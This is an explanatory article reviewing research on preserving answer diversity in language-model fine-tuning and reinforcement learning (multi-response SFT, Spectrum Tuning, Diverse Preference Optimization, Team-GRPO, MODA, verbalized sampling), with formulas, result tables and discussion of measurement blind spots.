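Fine-tuning datasets usually pair each prompt with one response. If the prompt has several good answers, chance or a selection rule determines which one the model learns from. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-response training, which keeps K responses to each prompt and averages the loss over them. The "modes" in the title are the different kinds of valid answer.

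Suppose 40% of the good answers to the toll question oppose the toll. If training uses one of them chosen at random, there is a 60% chance that it won't oppose the toll. With four, the chance that none will oppose it is 13%. A model trained on one answer per question can still learn the split if the dataset contains many similar questions, because some of their answers will express opposition. The random choice of answer matters most when each prompt is unlike the rest.

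With N prompts, the variance of the average training loss is

V_prompt/N + V_response/(NK)

where V_prompt measures how much the loss varies between prompts and V_response how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second term. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a new response, the best K is √(c × V_response/V_prompt).

Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, first with one random response per prompt and then with two. They measured the loss on responses the model had not seen.

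| Dataset | V_response/V_prompt | Loss, one response | Loss, two responses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

The ratio identifies the two datasets that gain most but is only a rough guide to the size of the gain. If prompts cost ten times as much as responses, the best number of responses per prompt under the formula is about three for the first two datasets and one for the others.

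A second response also doubles the number of training examples, which could lower the loss by itself. In another experiment, training on four different answers to one prompt, instead of one, reduced the loss from 1.691 to 1.622. Training on four paraphrases of the prompt with nearly identical answers reduced it to 1.630, so most of the improvement was possible without varied answers.

The rule for choosing responses also affects how varied the outputs are. Choosing at random preserves the proportions of different answers among the candidates, though it cannot restore answers that the model writing the candidates no longer gives. Keeping the highest-scoring responses changes those proportions, and Amin and colleagues prove that a larger pool of candidates can make this worse. If one kind of answer dominates the very top scores, the selection eventually contains nothing else. In their experiments,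 keeping the highest-scoring responses produced the highest rewards and the least varied outputs.

### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train a model on whole distributions of answers. Each training example describes a source, such as one person's survey responses, and then lists several outputs from it in random order. They compute log loss only on the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit, in the right proportions. It can then use each output to improve its prediction of the next.

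The team collected more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, poems and random draws, and kept some for testing. They trained base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on the rest, then sampled 100 responses to each of 22 tasks with checkable answers. The last column of the table shows the results of a separate test, which measured the average divergence from known distributions, most of them distributions of human answers.

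| Version | Distinct valid answers, description only | Distinct valid answers, description and three examples | Divergence from known distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

Given three examples to imitate, a base model produces almost as many distinct valid answers as a Spectrum-Tuned one. The main gain from tuning is that the model can work from a description instead. The choice of training data contributes to this gain. With equal numbers of training sequences, training on a smaller version of the Spectrum Tuning dataset led to 21.8 distinct valid answers from a description, compared with 12.7 for data from tasks with one correct answer.

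Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are less reliable than instruction-tuned models. Given only a description, more than 60% of their outputs were valid, compared with more than 70% for instruction-tuned models. On general benchmarks, they performed about as well as base models and worse than instruction-tuned ones. When human annotators judged Gemma's answers to chat prompts, the Spectrum-tuned model gave more distinct usable answers on NoveltyBench than its base or instruction-tuned version. On Infinity-Chat, it gave no more than the base model and often missed requirements such as a five-word limit.

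More variety is not always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the distribution they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can correct either too little or too much variety.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

Semantic Voting prefers the most typical response and rejects an unusual one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do the reverse, with a check on quality:

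1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The method sets aside the responses that score close to the maximum and those that score close to the minimum.
3. The most unusual high-scoring response becomes the preferred half of a pair, and the most common low-scoring response becomes the rejected half.
4. The model trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

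A threshold defines "close" as a percentage of the range of scores. At 0%, the method is the same as standard DPO. The developer also chooses how to measure rarity, for example by how low a probability the model assigns to a response. Step 3 may pick odd responses that the reward model scores too highly.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to generate a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before this training, it produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table gives results from 10,000 outputs per model, for the versions that generated new pairs throughout training.

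| Training | Distinct values per attribute | Outputs in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The gain had almost no downside here, but the task was easy because every correctly formatted person earned the same reward. The next task was to list five words for a story with a given title. With a 30% threshold, the lists had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues call this an increase in story diversity, but the outputs were only word lists. When the original Llama turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, the advantage in distinct words shrank to 15%, with a 2.3% lower score.

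### How a diversity bonus can backfire

In reinforcement learning, the obvious way to preserve variety is to add a bonus for responses that differ from the others in their group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO can cancel this bonus or reverse its effect.

Suppose a group contains two responses of quality q₁ and q₂, and each earns a bonus b for differing from the other. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the first response's relative score is

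(q₁ + b) − [(q₁ + q₂)/2 + b] = (q₁ − q₂)/2

The bonus disappears. Two good answers that differ and two copies of one good answer all score zero.

Some methods multiply quality by the bonus instead, with a reward of q(1 + λd), where d is the distance between the responses and λ is the weight on diversity. The relative score is then ½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd). Suppose λ is 2 and two answers about the toll have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7. They score +0.1 and −0.1 if they make the same point (d = 0), and +0.3 and −0.3 if they take opposite positions (d = 1). The bonus therefore triples the pressure against the slightly weaker position when the two answers disagree, which makes outputs more alike.

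Larger groups only partly fix this. An unusual response raises the bonuses of the other responses in its group as well as its own, which raises the mean that GRPO subtracts. In a group of K responses, a simple pairwise bonus keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight. This fraction is a third for groups of four and three-sevenths for groups of eight, and it is always less than half.

Team-GRPO, the correction Gao and colleagues propose, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward. It takes the total reward of the group's K responses and subtracts K/(K − 1) times the total the others would have earned without that response. Suppose two responses support the toll and one opposes it. Each has a quality of 1 and earns a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that differ from it, so the rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 2. GRPO gives the supporting responses −0.17 each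 and the opposing one +0.33, while Team-GRPO gives them −1, −1 and +2. Part of the difference is only scale, but Team-GRPO also gives the bonus four times as much weight relative to quality.

The error also affects rewards meant to match known opinion shares. If the target is 60% support and 40% opposition, the paper's formulas predict these final outputs.

| Method | Supports toll | Opposes toll |
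|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 100% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of four | 80% | 20% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 73% | 27% |
| Team-GRPO, any group size | 60% | 40% |

Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, which had to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country. Before training, the squared distance from the country's real answers averaged 0.20. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, and at least 90% of the model's samples agreed on almost every question. Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

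They then trained the model on open-ended requests, using the multiplied reward and groups of two. After training, they sampled ten responses to each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts. Utility, the benchmark's main score, adds up the quality of the distinct answers, giving less weight to later ones.

| Training | Distinct answers in ten | Quality of first response | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 7.58 | 4.01 |
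| GRPO | 2.65 | 9.04 | 3.44 |
| Team-GRPO | 4.56 | 8.51 | 4.61 |

Team-GRPO scores 0.53 quality points lower than GRPO but still well above the untrained model. It gives 4.56 distinct answers, only slightly more than the untrained model, so the method mainly keeps training from reducing that number. As the formula predicts, doubling λ from 1 to 2 reduced GRPO's distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65 and raised Team-GRPO's from 4.01 to 4.56.

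The training reward and the benchmark's quality scores came from the same family of reward models, which could have inflated the scores of both trained versions. But the pattern held when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged responses to 100 of the prompts. Team-GRPO gave 4.36 distinct answers and GRPO gave 2.27, while their first responses scored 5.50 and 5.82 for quality, respectively.

### Variety on request

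*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA, which trains one model to work in two modes. In diverse mode, the system prompt assigns a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", and the user collects answers from several roles. Without a role, the model gives its standard answer, which suits questions where the user doesn't want variety, such as when Einstein was born.

During training, six roles answer each prompt. Every answer earns a quality reward. Answers that pass a quality threshold, based on the original model's answers to that prompt, also earn a diversity reward equal to their distance from the nearest of the other five. Penalties discourage excessive length and mixed languages. MODA trains with GRPO, but the proof by Gao and colleagues does not directly cover roles with different prompts, because it assumes that every response in a group comes from the same prompt.

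These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. Accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks in standard mode.

| Version | Embedding distance, Infinity-Chat | NoveltyBench utility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 0.132 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| MODA, no reasoning | 0.482 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| Original, reasoning | 0.136 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| MODA, reasoning | 0.909 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

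Without reasoning, MODA improved all three measures. With reasoning, embedding distance rose much further, but utility fell by almost a third. Utility rewards distinct answers, so the added variety evidently did not make up for worse responses. On two tests of scientific ideas, MODA also scored slightly lower on quality than the original model, with or without reasoning.

The numbered roles may matter less than the reward. In shorter training runs without reasoning, the full method reached a distance of 0.257, and a version that used role 1 for every answer reached 0.239.

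### Asking for a distribution

Annotators' preferences may cause part of the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, report that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. They call this typicality bias and attribute it to people's preference for familiar text. A reward model that predicts these judgments perfectly will reproduce the bias.

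The KL-penalised objective then amplifies this bias. Suppose the bias adds α log π_ref(y) to a response's reward. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and a 3:1 preference for algebra over geometry becomes 9:1 instead of staying 3:1.

Verbalized sampling, like min-p sampling, needs no further training. VentureBeat gives the instruction as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model lists jokes about coffee with probabilities such as 0.35 and 0.25, and a program then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The approach relies on models being able to describe a distribution more accurately than they sample from it.

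Zhang and colleagues found that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. More capable models benefited more.

The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers at once, since a model that writes five answers in one response can avoid repeating itself. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 50 answers, also asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers from 89.8% to 84.3%, and raised the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 88.6% to 89.8%. These questions had countable answers, so the result may not extend to stories or jokes.

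### When variety is the wrong reward

A diversity bonus can make a model's responses disagree about facts. Suppose traffic counts show that the toll reduced traffic. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and both responses in a pair earn a bonus of 1 if they differ. If the model is right with probability p, the average reward per response is p + 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.75. A model that maximised this reward would therefore deny the fact in a quarter of its responses. Team-GRPO would train the model toward that result. Under GRPO with groups of two, the bonus would have no effect, and the model would learn to always give the correct answer.

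Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Under Team-GRPO, the model settled into choosing them 54%, 29%, 14% and 4% of the time, as the theory predicts, so it sometimes chose the worthless option.

In the most extreme case, *Forty Shades of Blue* removed the quality reward from MODA. Embedding distance rose to 0.993, compared with 0.257 for the full method in the same set of runs. But accuracy on the general benchmarks in diverse mode was 10.7%, compared with 71.6% for the full method. Simply adding quality and diversity together also failed when diversity had ten times the weight, with an accuracy of 5.7%.

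Even the full method's examples include doubtful variety that embedding distance counts as success. When asked to name a rum cocktail, the original Qwen3-8B suggested a piña colada three times and a margarita, normally a tequila drink, three times. MODA's six roles gave six different drinks, including a mojito, but several appear to be invented, such as the "Midnight Mallard" and the "Phantom of the Caribbean". When asked for a reply to White's opening move in chess, one role gave another move for White.

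Every measure in these experiments has a blind spot of this kind.

| Measure | Method it evaluated | What it fails to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen responses | Multi-response training | Which answers the model has dropped |
| Distinct valid strings | Spectrum Tuning | Different wordings of the same answer |
| Distinct words | Diverse Preference Optimization | New words for an old idea |
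| Embedding distance | MODA | Errors, irrelevance and reversed opinions in similar words |
| Distance from survey shares | Spectrum Tuning, Team-GRPO | How well the model can argue for each view |
| Distinct answers and utility | Team-GRPO | Whether the reasons for the differences are real |

The last limitation, and the hardest to fix, is that NoveltyBench's score can't distinguish several good answers from one uncertain judgment. One prompt asks for the single best first phone for a teenager. Across ten responses, the untrained model named four phones, the GRPO model three and the Team-GRPO model six, each with its own justification. The benchmark scores the six as better coverage of the good answers, but they could also be one uncertain judgment with six confident explanations.
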